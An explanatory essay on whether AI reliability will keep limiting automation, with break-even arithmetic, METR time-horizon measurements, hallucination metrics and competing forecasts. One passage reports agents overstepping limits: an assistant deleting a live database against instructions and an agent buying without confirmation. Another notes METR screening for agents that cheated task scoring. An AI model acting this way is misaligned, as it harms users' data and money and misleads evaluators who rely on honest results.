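# Whether falling hallucination rates and longer agent task horizons will remove reliability as a limit on automation

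## What a reliability brake is and how AI errors are measured

Large language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write text and computer code in response to plain-language instructions, make mistakes. Some are obvious, such as a program that will not run, but others look like correct work, such as a citation of a court ruling that does not exist. Users therefore have to check the output, correct it, or avoid using the models for jobs in which a mistake would do serious damage. A reliability brake is the resulting loss of automation or productivity gains.

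*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic. Participants named unreliability, including the burden of verifying the output, more often than any other worry about AI.

How much an AI's mistakes matter depends on whether a person checks its work before it takes effect. Programmers adopted AI coding assistants in large numbers even though the assistants were often wrong, because programmers read the code before using it. A customer-service chatbot that issues refunds on its own has no such check. Rabanser and colleagues focus mainly on agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when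 it works alone.

### The break-even calculation

Some arithmetic shows how a 90% success rate can be enough for one job and far too low for another. Let H be the cost of having a human do a task, A the cost of one AI attempt, and C the checking cost, which is the time or money needed to find out whether the output is right. The success rate, p, is the share of attempts that end in an acceptable result. L is the loss from an undetected error, which is a wrong output that people use because nobody noticed it was wrong.

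Take a firm that checks everything, and assume for now that the check never misses. The firm pays A + C on every task. In a share 1 − p of cases the check turns up a failure, and an employee then does the job from scratch for H. The average bill is A + C + (1 − p)H, which is smaller than H whenever

A + C < pH.

A firm that skips the check saves C and carries the errors instead. Its average bill is A + (1 − p)L, so the AI pays for itself if

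A + (1 − p)L < H.

Suppose that the human costs $100 a task, the AI attempt $5 and the check $20. With the check, the AI breaks even at a success rate of only 25%, because each failure adds just the $25 spent on the attempt and the check. Without the check, and with a loss of $10,000 for each error that slips through, the AI has to succeed more than about 99% of the time to save money. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would cost the firm an average of $35 a task with checking and $1,005 without it.

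Changing one input at a time gives a rough sense of which ones matter. In every row below, the human costs $100 and the AI attempt costs $5.

| Arrangement | Success rate above which the AI saves money |
|---|---|
| Perfect check costing $20 | 25% |
| Perfect check costing $60 | 65% |
| Check costing $95 or more | none is high enough |
| $20 check that catches 90% of errors; each missed error costs $10,000 | about 93% |
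| No check; each error costs $1,000 | 90.5% |
| No check; each error costs $10,000 | 99.05% |
| No check; each error costs $100,000 | 99.905% |

The required reliability therefore depends as much on the cost of checking and the loss from an error as on the AI. When checking a piece of work costs about as much as doing it, using the AI with a check isn't worthwhile at any success rate, so the firm has to trust the AI without checking or leave the work with people. I think the fourth row is closest to ordinary office work, where reviewers miss some errors. If one error in ten gets past the reviewer, the required reliability rises from 25% to about 93%.

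This calculation favors the employee by assuming they never make errors. If employees also let a $10,000 error through on one task in a hundred, their work costs $200 a task, and the unchecked AI needs to be only about 98% reliable to match them on cost. Between 99.05% and about 99.8%, the unchecked AI is cheaper than an error-free employee, but the AI with a $20 check is cheaper still. Removing the check saves money only above about 99.8%.

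*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) works out a more general version. In its model, a worker decides how much of the work to delegate and how much effort to spend verifying it. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns, and workers differ in how well they catch them. The worker's gain is proportional to the share of work delegated, so the best choice is nearly always all or nothing. A tiny difference in checking skill can then switch a worker from careful review to none. The model also separates the worker's stake from the employer's. An employee who bears only a small part of L may rationally skip a check that the firm would have wanted, and a better AI can make this worse by making it look safer to skip the check. These are theorems about rational workers, and the size of the effect in actual offices would have to be measured separately.

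Real prices for H and C are harder to find. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, prices each task at its estimated completion time multiplied by the median hourly wage. It also estimates the cost of a routine much like the one above, in which an expert samples an answer from the AI, reviews it, tries again if it is poor, and does the job by hand if the answers are still poor. The tasks took an expert seven hours on average, and each comparison of two or more pieces of work took over an hour to grade. That suggests a checking cost of perhaps a seventh of H, although ranking finished documents is easier than finding every error in one.

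METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, has tried to measure a break-even point directly. Its "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become...* in July 2026, is the budget at which spending on an AI or on a human yields the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI yields more. In a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, six AI models had horizons from $0 to $3,300. METR considers its estimate of the human cost, about $2,500 for each one-percent speedup, very uncertain.

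The brake is temporary if p rises or C falls until most tasks pass one of the two tests, and lasting if a large share of tasks never do. L depends mostly on the job, so a better AI does little to change it. The hard cases are tasks where errors are both expensive and difficult to spot. Thomas Kwa, in a January note on the limits of METR's own measurements, puts the required success rate for some of these at 98% or more (METR, 2026).

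### Success rates and time horizons

An agent may almost always complete a two-minute task and almost never a two-day one, so a success rate means little unless we know the tasks. METR therefore uses the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, at which a model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A very short one, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. One of the harder ones, making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster, takes eight hours.

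To measure the length of a task, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the AI, asks them to work as fast as they can, and times them. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. This happens most with long tasks. When METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks, it had human timings for only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more.

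The AI then attempts every task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on short tasks towards zero on long ones. If t is the human time for a task, the predicted success rate is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The fit supplies two numbers for each AI model. One is h, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, since setting t equal to h gives one half. The other is β, the steepness of the fall. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate, a formula that METR (2026) sets out in a March analysis of its own modelling choices:

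horizon at rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At 80% the bracket equals one quarter, so an AI with β = 1 has an 80% horizon a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. A flatter curve widens the gap. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR first published horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80% for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. These imply a β of about 0.6.

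Plotting models' time horizons against their release dates shows how long the best models' time horizon takes to double. Kwa and colleagues estimated this doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

An AI with a two-hour horizon fails half of its attempts at tasks that take a person two hours, though it usually works much faster than a person would. The horizon therefore does not mean that a manager can hand over every task shorter than two hours. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a graph built on 50% success does not address reliable performance at all. METR largely concedes the point. Kwa adds in his January note that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of automation, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to sort out.

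Researchers can't yet measure a 99% horizon, which would be the obvious remedy. Kwa estimates that it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no AI could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out at zero.

Human completion time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. METR found in its March analysis that one person's time on a task can easily differ from the task's typical length by a factor of three. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold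 gains.

A more basic problem for the break-even calculation is that METR's tests estimate p on tasks where the cost of checking (C) and the loss from a mistake (L) are close to zero. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the tasks are well defined and easy to verify, and Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's admission that very few of them punish mistakes.

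### Hallucination rates and abstention

A success rate counts all failures equally, but some cost much more than others. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, and it costs L if nobody catches it. A model abstains when it declines to answer or says that it does not know, which sends the job back to a person at cost H.

In the worked example, an unchecked AI with a 90% success rate cost $1,005 a task, compared with $100 for a human. Suppose the AI is still right on 90% of tasks but abstains on 9.5% and is wrong on only 0.5%. The average cost per task is then $5 for the attempt, $9.50 for the work that goes back to people and $50 in expected losses. The total is $64.50, which is less than the human cost even though the success rate has not changed.

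A hallucination rate is how often a model hallucinates on a test, but the denominator varies between tests. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, the rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. It therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not the chance that a particular answer is false.

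A model with a lower hallucination rate can still give more false answers. Suppose one model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of the 40 questions it did not get right, or 25%. Another gets 95 right, gets 4 wrong and abstains once, for a rate of 4 out of 5, or 80%. For this reason Artificial Analysis also reports accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and a net score that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and is unaffected by abstentions. Real models also rank differently on these measures. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy.

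### Consistency and nines

Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result each time it is given the same task. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half has the same 50% success rate as one with an even chance on every task. The first is far more useful, because its owner can learn which half to hand over and then stop checking that half. The second agent's owner has to check every output.

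Rabanser and colleagues score how consistently an agent succeeds or fails on the same task. They run each task several times, double its success rate, subtract one and square the result, then average over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. Real agents fall in between. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports on GPT-5, an OpenAI model released in August 2025, using tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest.

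Another way to express consistency is to compare the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds with the chance that all of them do. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, at least one of five attempts is almost certain to succeed, but all five succeed only 59% of the time. The first figure matters to a programmer who can test five drafts and keep the best, while the second matters to a bank whose agent handles the same request five times a day.

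Engineers describe very high success rates by counting nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine cuts failures tenfold. The last three rows of the table above follow the same pattern, because an AI that nobody checks needs about one more nine for every tenfold rise in the cost of an undetected error. Some industries set much higher targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which is nine nines for each hour flown, counting only catastrophes.

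### The models of 2023 to 2025

The models that gave AI its reputation for unreliability scored poorly on these measures, and newer ones have since replaced them. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of about four minutes. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, reached about 40 minutes, according to Lee. In the 2025 GDPval comparisons, experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than a professional's 47.6% of the time. Every model tested sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

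Some AI failures in this period caused harm in real use. Rabanser and colleagues list an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice.

The kinds of errors models made were already changing. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1. GPT-4's most common error was repeating an action that had failed, which it did in 12 runs, compared with 2 for o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early. Its failures were also on harder tasks, because it had solved more of the easy ones.

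## The case that the brake is temporary

Those who think the reliability brake is temporary expect models' failures to keep moving to harder tasks, as o1's did, until models fail at few valuable tasks. They include the AI company Anthropic, the AI Futures Project (the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario), and METR staff such as Ajeya Cotra.

The case rests on four claims. First, performance at high success rates improves at the same pace as performance at 50%, so high reliability arrives later but does arrive. Second, models learn when to abstain and how to check their own work. Third, AI systems check each other, which leaves people less to check. Fourth, AI speeds up AI research, so all of these improvements arrive sooner. Most of the public argument in late 2026 has been about the speed of AI research, but the case depends at least as much on the claim about high success rates.

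### Low reliability as a delay

In the notes to its horizon tracker, METR says that its 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so it expects true horizons at higher success rates "to show a similar trend". If so, later models will succeed 99% of the time on tasks that today's models complete half the time.

METR's horizon formula turns this into a waiting time. If all horizons double every d months and β, the steepness of the curve, stays the same, the horizon at rate p reaches today's 50% level after

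wait = (d/β) × log₂(p/(1 − p)).

The table uses a β of 0.6, which is roughly what Claude Opus 4.5's published horizons imply. The seven-month doubling time is Kwa and colleagues' estimate for 2019 to 2025, and the four-month one is an assumed faster pace.

| Success rate | Doublings needed | Wait if horizons double every 7 months | Wait if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.3 | 23 months | 13 months |
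| 99% | 11.0 | 77 months | 44 months |
| 99.9% | 16.6 | 116 months | 66 months |

Each extra nine of reliability adds a wait of about 39 months at the slower pace and 22 at the faster one. A temporary brake can therefore last a long time. At the slower pace, a firm that needs 99.9% reliability on tasks that models now complete half the time would wait almost ten years. The last two rows also extrapolate the curve into a range that nobody has measured.

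Real jobs are messier than METR's tasks, but this may only delay automation. In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (Windows on Theory, 2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that models face a large "messiness tax" outside the laboratory. He suspects that it divides the length of task they can handle by a constant and leaves the growth rate unchanged. If agents could manage real tasks only a tenth as long as their test horizon, that horizon would have to double another 3.3 times to make up the difference.

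Horizons have grown faster than Cotra expected. In January 2026 she predicted that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecast already looked much too conservative and that she now guessed more than 100 hours. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

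She also reported that METR's set had 19 software tasks it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. On the view that reliability follows with a delay, the other ten are the next tasks that models will solve reliably.

### Abstaining and self-checking

Abstaining saves money only if a model can tell which of its answers are doubtful. Suppose that it can estimate the chance, q, that an answer is correct. An unchecked answer then costs (1 − q)L on average and an abstention costs H, so the model should answer only when

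q > 1 − H/L.

In the earlier example, where a person costs $100 and an undetected error $10,000, the threshold is 99%.

Supporters can point to falling hallucination rates on some tests, and to agents that run their own code and fix what breaks. The rule fails when a model is overconfident. If it assigns 99% confidence to answers that are right only 95% of the time, the expected loss per answer is $500 instead of $100, and the firm would have done better to pay the human.

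A model that declines 30% of its jobs also leaves that 30% for people to do, however honest it is about the rest. Abstention can make errors less damaging early on, but only better models can shrink the share of jobs declined.

### AI that checks AI

If AI systems could do the checking, people would have less of it to do. Where errors are expensive, catching more of them matters far more than making each check cheaper. In the earlier example, a check cost $20 and caught 90% of errors, each missed error cost $10,000, and the AI had to succeed about 93% of the time to save money. If an AI did an equally good check for $2, the required success rate would fall only to about 91.5%. If the $2 check caught 99% of errors, the required rate would fall to about 53%.

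METR's own procedure is a modest working example. After an evaluation, it uses language models, keyword searches and manual flagging to find runs in which an agent may have cheated the scoring. Several people then review the flagged runs and make the final decision.

Cotra goes further and argues that if agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some might manage others, handing out work and keeping records, and the team could make progress on a project of any size. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people, but a project that takes months usually breaks into smaller pieces.

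Checking matters a great deal because errors accumulate. If a project has 25 parts and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, all 25 will be right in about 7% of projects. If a checker catches 90% of the errors, and the agent redoes each rejected part until the checker accepts it, the figure rises to about 76%. The 76% assumes that attempts are independent and that the checker never rejects good work. A checker built from the same model as the agent may fail to recognize the kinds of errors the agent makes, which would lower the figure.

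Cotra doubts that the arrangement will fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. She thinks it could still work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, because agents are cheaper and more patient than people.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All the waits in the table get shorter if the doubling time does. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed outside evidence on whether AI research is speeding up.

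METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes METR's text at length on thezvi, writes that their access included test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute (the processing power used to train models) and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. They also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

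The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. METR found that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae reports that Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October.

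METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but METR did not think these could explain how long it has lasted, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taken literally, that means Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without the AI.

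METR also looked for obstacles that could stop progress over the next 12 months, such as shortages of data or compute or a lack of new algorithms, and saw no evidence of significant ones. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in, and it says it is not confident in this conclusion.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal, and says its team still disagrees about how to read the evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's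 conclusions match his own, but that revealing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster.

There are reasons to trust METR's judgement anyway. It takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access and free use of their models, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes. It has also criticised Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier one did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey gave readers so little information. According to KSL, METR also found that the public report of August understated the acceleration.

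In informal polls, Anthropic's employees put their productivity at up to 12 times what it would be without AI, but METR called this very weak evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that each engineer was contributing eight times as many lines of code per day, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa suggests in a July 2026 note for METR that this could be because AI code is wordier and much of it is low-stakes code that nobody would have written before. Because research needs compute as well as labour, he guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for research as a whole to go twice as fast.

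The assessment is weaker evidence about the reliability brake than about research speed. The index favours tasks whose results are easy to verify, and the brake was never strong on those tasks. Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and had made few fully autonomous contributions so far. The speed-up therefore shows how valuable an AI that makes mistakes can be when experts direct its work and review it for errors.

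Agents working alone have done less well in public tests. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's July contest to speed up the training of a small language model. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of only about 1% and 1.5%.

### Spending as a rival explanation

In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, describes sceptical reactions to Anthropic's progress. Sceptics, including researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, complained that the public evidence was thin, or that the growth in capabilities seemed to come from even faster growth in spending on compute.

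METR's finding rules out faster growth in training compute, but a company also pays for experiments and for running the agents that write its code, and those budgets have had room to grow. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. If Anthropic's AI helps more each month because the company buys more of it, then METR and the sceptics are partly describing the same thing, and the speed-up would slow when spending slowed.

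Progress in other fields has needed growing inputs too. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* cites a finding by Nicholas Bloom and three fellow economists that keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes 18 times as much research input as in 1971. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the writer and technologist Ramez Naam estimated in September that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

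But if reliability follows capability with a delay, steady progress is enough to make the brake temporary, even without a self-sustaining loop. Slower spending would lengthen the doubling time, and the waits in the table would grow proportionally, but the tasks would still be automated eventually.

### The AI Futures forecasts

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates twice since it published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises the original scenario, in which coding agents substantially speed up AI research in 2027 and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives by early 2028. By January 2026, according to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, the group expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034.

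In November 2026, after METR's assessment, the forecast moved back to 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that the forecasters all think an AI able to take over AI research will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had previously put his median date for an AI able to take over AI research at about 2030.

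This forecast adds little independent support to METR's finding, because the group names that finding as its biggest reason for changing the forecast. It also shows that the dates depend heavily on the latest data. The project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, had thought there was only about a 4% chance that progress would speed up as it did.

Some economists expect large effects without accepting the whole argument. Noah Smith, who introduced Naam's essay on his blog, is agnostic about an intelligence explosion but thinks AI will probably soon be strongly superhuman in most or all respects. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reject the idea of an intelligence explosion but still expect explosive economic growth, though on a timescale of decades.

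### What the case depends on

The case depends most on the claim that task horizons at high reliability follow the trend at 50% reliability. If that is true and AI research stops accelerating, reliability will still stop limiting automation, only later. If it is false, faster research will mostly produce models that can do longer tasks half the time, and people will have to check those tasks too. Removing the limit would then depend mostly on abstention and AI checkers, which would have to catch nearly all the errors that matter.

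The claim would fail if β kept falling as horizons grew. If 50% horizons doubled every four months and 80% horizons every eight, the ratio between them would double every eight months, and the delay would keep growing. Claude Opus 4.5 was an early hint of this. Its 50% horizon was the longest METR had recorded, but its 80% horizon was about the same as that of older models, as The Decoder noted. This is only one model tested on a small number of tasks, so the trend across many models matters more.

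Barak's fixed messiness tax could fail in the same way if results in real work fell further behind test results each month. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this is already happening. He reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

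## The case that the brake will last

If results in real work are falling behind test results, as Naam argues, they could still catch up. Several writers think they will do so slowly or not at all. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, thinks that rare errors take as much work to remove as common ones. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that organisations can hand over work only as fast as they learn where AI fails. Gary Marcus blames the design of neural networks. The economist Christian Catalini and two co-authors expect people to run out of capacity to check AI work. Each argument could be right even if the others are wrong, and they differ on whether the brake is permanent or just slow to release.

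### The march of nines

Karpathy made his argument in an October 2025 interview, Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the work people do). He said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has only reached its first nine, and that "every single nine is the same amount of work." By his loose count, Tesla achieved two or three nines in his five years there. He applies the claim only to work where failure has serious consequences, which for him includes software that holds people's personal data but not programs that someone writes for fun.

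Reliability will probably keep limiting automation because of unusual cases. Suppose a customer-service agent receives many types of request, and the frequency of the k-th most common type is proportional to 1/k². If the agent handles only the 10 most common types, it fails on about 6% of requests. With 100 types it fails on 0.6%, and with 1,000 on 0.06%. Each tenfold cut in failures requires handling ten times as many types, and the new ones are hard to find because they are so rare. The thousandth type turns up about once in 1.6 million requests.

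In this example, Karpathy's claim that each extra nine of reliability takes the same amount of work is optimistic, because it holds only if each round of fixes covers ten times as many types of request as the round before. A general improvement in a model might do that, since better reasoning helps with thousands of odd requests at once, but fixing them one by one would not.

The time needed to add each nine of reliability also depends on how fast effort grows. The table assumes that the next nine would take two years at today's level of effort, roughly Tesla's pace by Karpathy's count. If effort doubles every year, the work done in t years equals (2^t − 1)/ln 2 years of work at today's level.

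| Further nines | Equal cost per nine, constant effort | Equal cost per nine, effort doubles yearly | Each nine costs ten times the last, effort doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 2 | 4 years | 1.9 years | 4.0 years |
| 3 | 6 years | 2.4 years | 7.3 years |
| 4 | 8 years | 2.7 years | 10.6 years |

If each further nine of reliability takes the same effort and total effort keeps growing, the nines arrive faster and faster. If each nine takes ten times the effort of the last, exponential growth in effort only keeps the pace steady, at a little over three years per nine. If effort then stopped growing, progress would almost stop, because three further nines would take 222 years at today's level of effort. Reliability would therefore reach a ceiling only if the effort needed for each nine rises steeply and total effort levels off.

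METR's formula also gives a steady pace, about 39 months per added nine of reliability at the older doubling time, but spending on AI grew steeply over the same years. If spending had tripled every year, each nine would have cost about 35 times as much as the one before. The money also bought success on longer tasks, so this doesn't measure the cost of a nine, but it does suggest that later nines have cost more than earlier ones.

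Patel argued to Karpathy that moving into a new field should take much less than a decade, because language models already have the general perception and common sense that self-driving engineers had to build. He added that copies of software cost very little to run. Karpathy accepted that software is far easier to spread than anything physical, but he doubted that models get as much for free as Patel suggested, and he thinks software engineering as a whole has more places to go wrong than driving. They agreed that speed makes the problem worse, because an agent that does a month of a person's work in a day, with the same error rate per task, makes a month's worth of mistakes every day.

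Karpathy himself predicts a delay. He calls the problems "tractable" and guesses that agents will need about ten years, until around 2035, to work like employees. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that ten years is not long, and that a gradual transition followed by slow adoption still leads to the same outcome.

Reliability data from 2027 to 2029 may not be enough to show whether Karpathy or the optimists are right. METR's formula implies that models won't succeed 99% of the time on tasks they now complete half the time until sometime between 2030 and 2033. The two sides disagree about whether progress will speed up. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project thinks likely, effort would grow much faster than in the table, and each additional nine of reliability should take noticeably less time by 2029. Karpathy's view implies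 that companies will still be reviewing AI-written code wherever a mistake is expensive.

### Reliability and the pace of institutions

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would hold even if extra nines of reliability were easy to achieve. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) separates AI methods, such as language models, from the products companies build with them and from people's adoption of those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but products and adoption take longer because someone has to find out how a product fails in a particular job.

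Narayanan and Kapoor explain the delay with a feedback loop. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, and its losses did no harm. A product that deals with the public also improves through use, but its maker can safely expand that use only a little at a time. Each expansion yields limited data, which the maker needs before the next one. They call the result the capability-reliability gap. They expect it even in travel booking and customer service, where errors do much less harm than in driving but still too much for an agent to learn freely by making them. Much of the necessary knowledge is also unwritten, and organisations may be unwilling to share it, so each sector may have to go through its own loop.

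One example is a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so the tool was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. A more powerful model trained on the same records could have picked up the same flaw.

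Experiences like this make institutions cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting criminal risk, and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They argue that economic change will take decades even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast. If they are right, METR's finding about Anthropic is weak evidence of how soon the brake will release.

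Their historical evidence supports slow adoption better than it supports unreliability as the cause. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station to show up in productivity figures, mainly because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers, not because motors were unreliable. Slow adoption of AI therefore wouldn't show that errors are the cause, since a company with a perfectly reliable agent might still need years to reorganise its work around it.

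In *New Paper*, a February 2026 post introducing their reliability measurements, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish accuracy (how often an agent fails) from reliability (the nature of its failures). They think that in unsupervised high-stakes work, the nature of the failures matters until accuracy reaches somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they do not think agents built on language models are on track to get there.

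In the break-even calculation, the unchecked AI from the earlier example needs 99.9% accuracy only when an undetected error costs about $95,000, and 99.999% only when it costs $9.5 million. Errors are that expensive in some medical, financial and engineering work, but not in most office tasks. The requirement of three to five nines could therefore hold back the riskiest jobs for many years while limiting automation elsewhere much less.

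Rabanser and colleagues found only modest gains in reliability over 18 months, but they acknowledge they could be wrong, since agents would reach 100% in three years if those gains continued in a straight line. They reject that projection because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Karpathy makes the same assumption, so their doubt that agents are on track also depends on how quickly the effort required grows.

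The argument better supports a slower rise in automation than a ceiling on it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that progress will stop, and they allow that AI might one day do every task people do now. They also expect people to move to new work and spend a growing part of their jobs controlling AI. If so, the brake would partly persist as a permanent need to check AI's work, even as total output kept growing.

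Their view is hard to test in the short run. In a September 2025 guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argued that disappointment with GPT-5 was a poor reason to adopt their view, since one release should not change anyone's mind that much. The same reasoning applies to abandoning it after one impressive release. They have kept to their position. A June 2026 post, listed in the newsletter's *At a glance*, is titled "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't".

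The next three years should still provide some evidence. Even if AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, which the AI Futures forecasters consider a real possibility, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that hospitals, banks and law firms would keep people reviewing consequential decisions through 2029. Their argument would be in doubt if many such organisations dropped human review within a year of a model passing the relevant tests and costly errors did not rise.

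### Marcus and the architecture

Marcus objects to the methods themselves. He has argued since the 1990s that neural networks, the technology behind language models, learn the patterns in their training examples without reliably learning the rules that produced them. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he describes a simple network that learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on even ones. A person who saw the same examples would probably guess the rule and copy an odd number correctly. The network gets the last digit wrong because every number in its training ended in 0.

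On this account, an invented court ruling and a strange mistake in an unusual case have the same cause. More training data makes more cases familiar, but the rare cases that matter for high reliability stay unfamiliar. Marcus has long recommended combining neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. If he is right, companies that keep enlarging the same kind of network will reach a limit on reliability, however much they spend.

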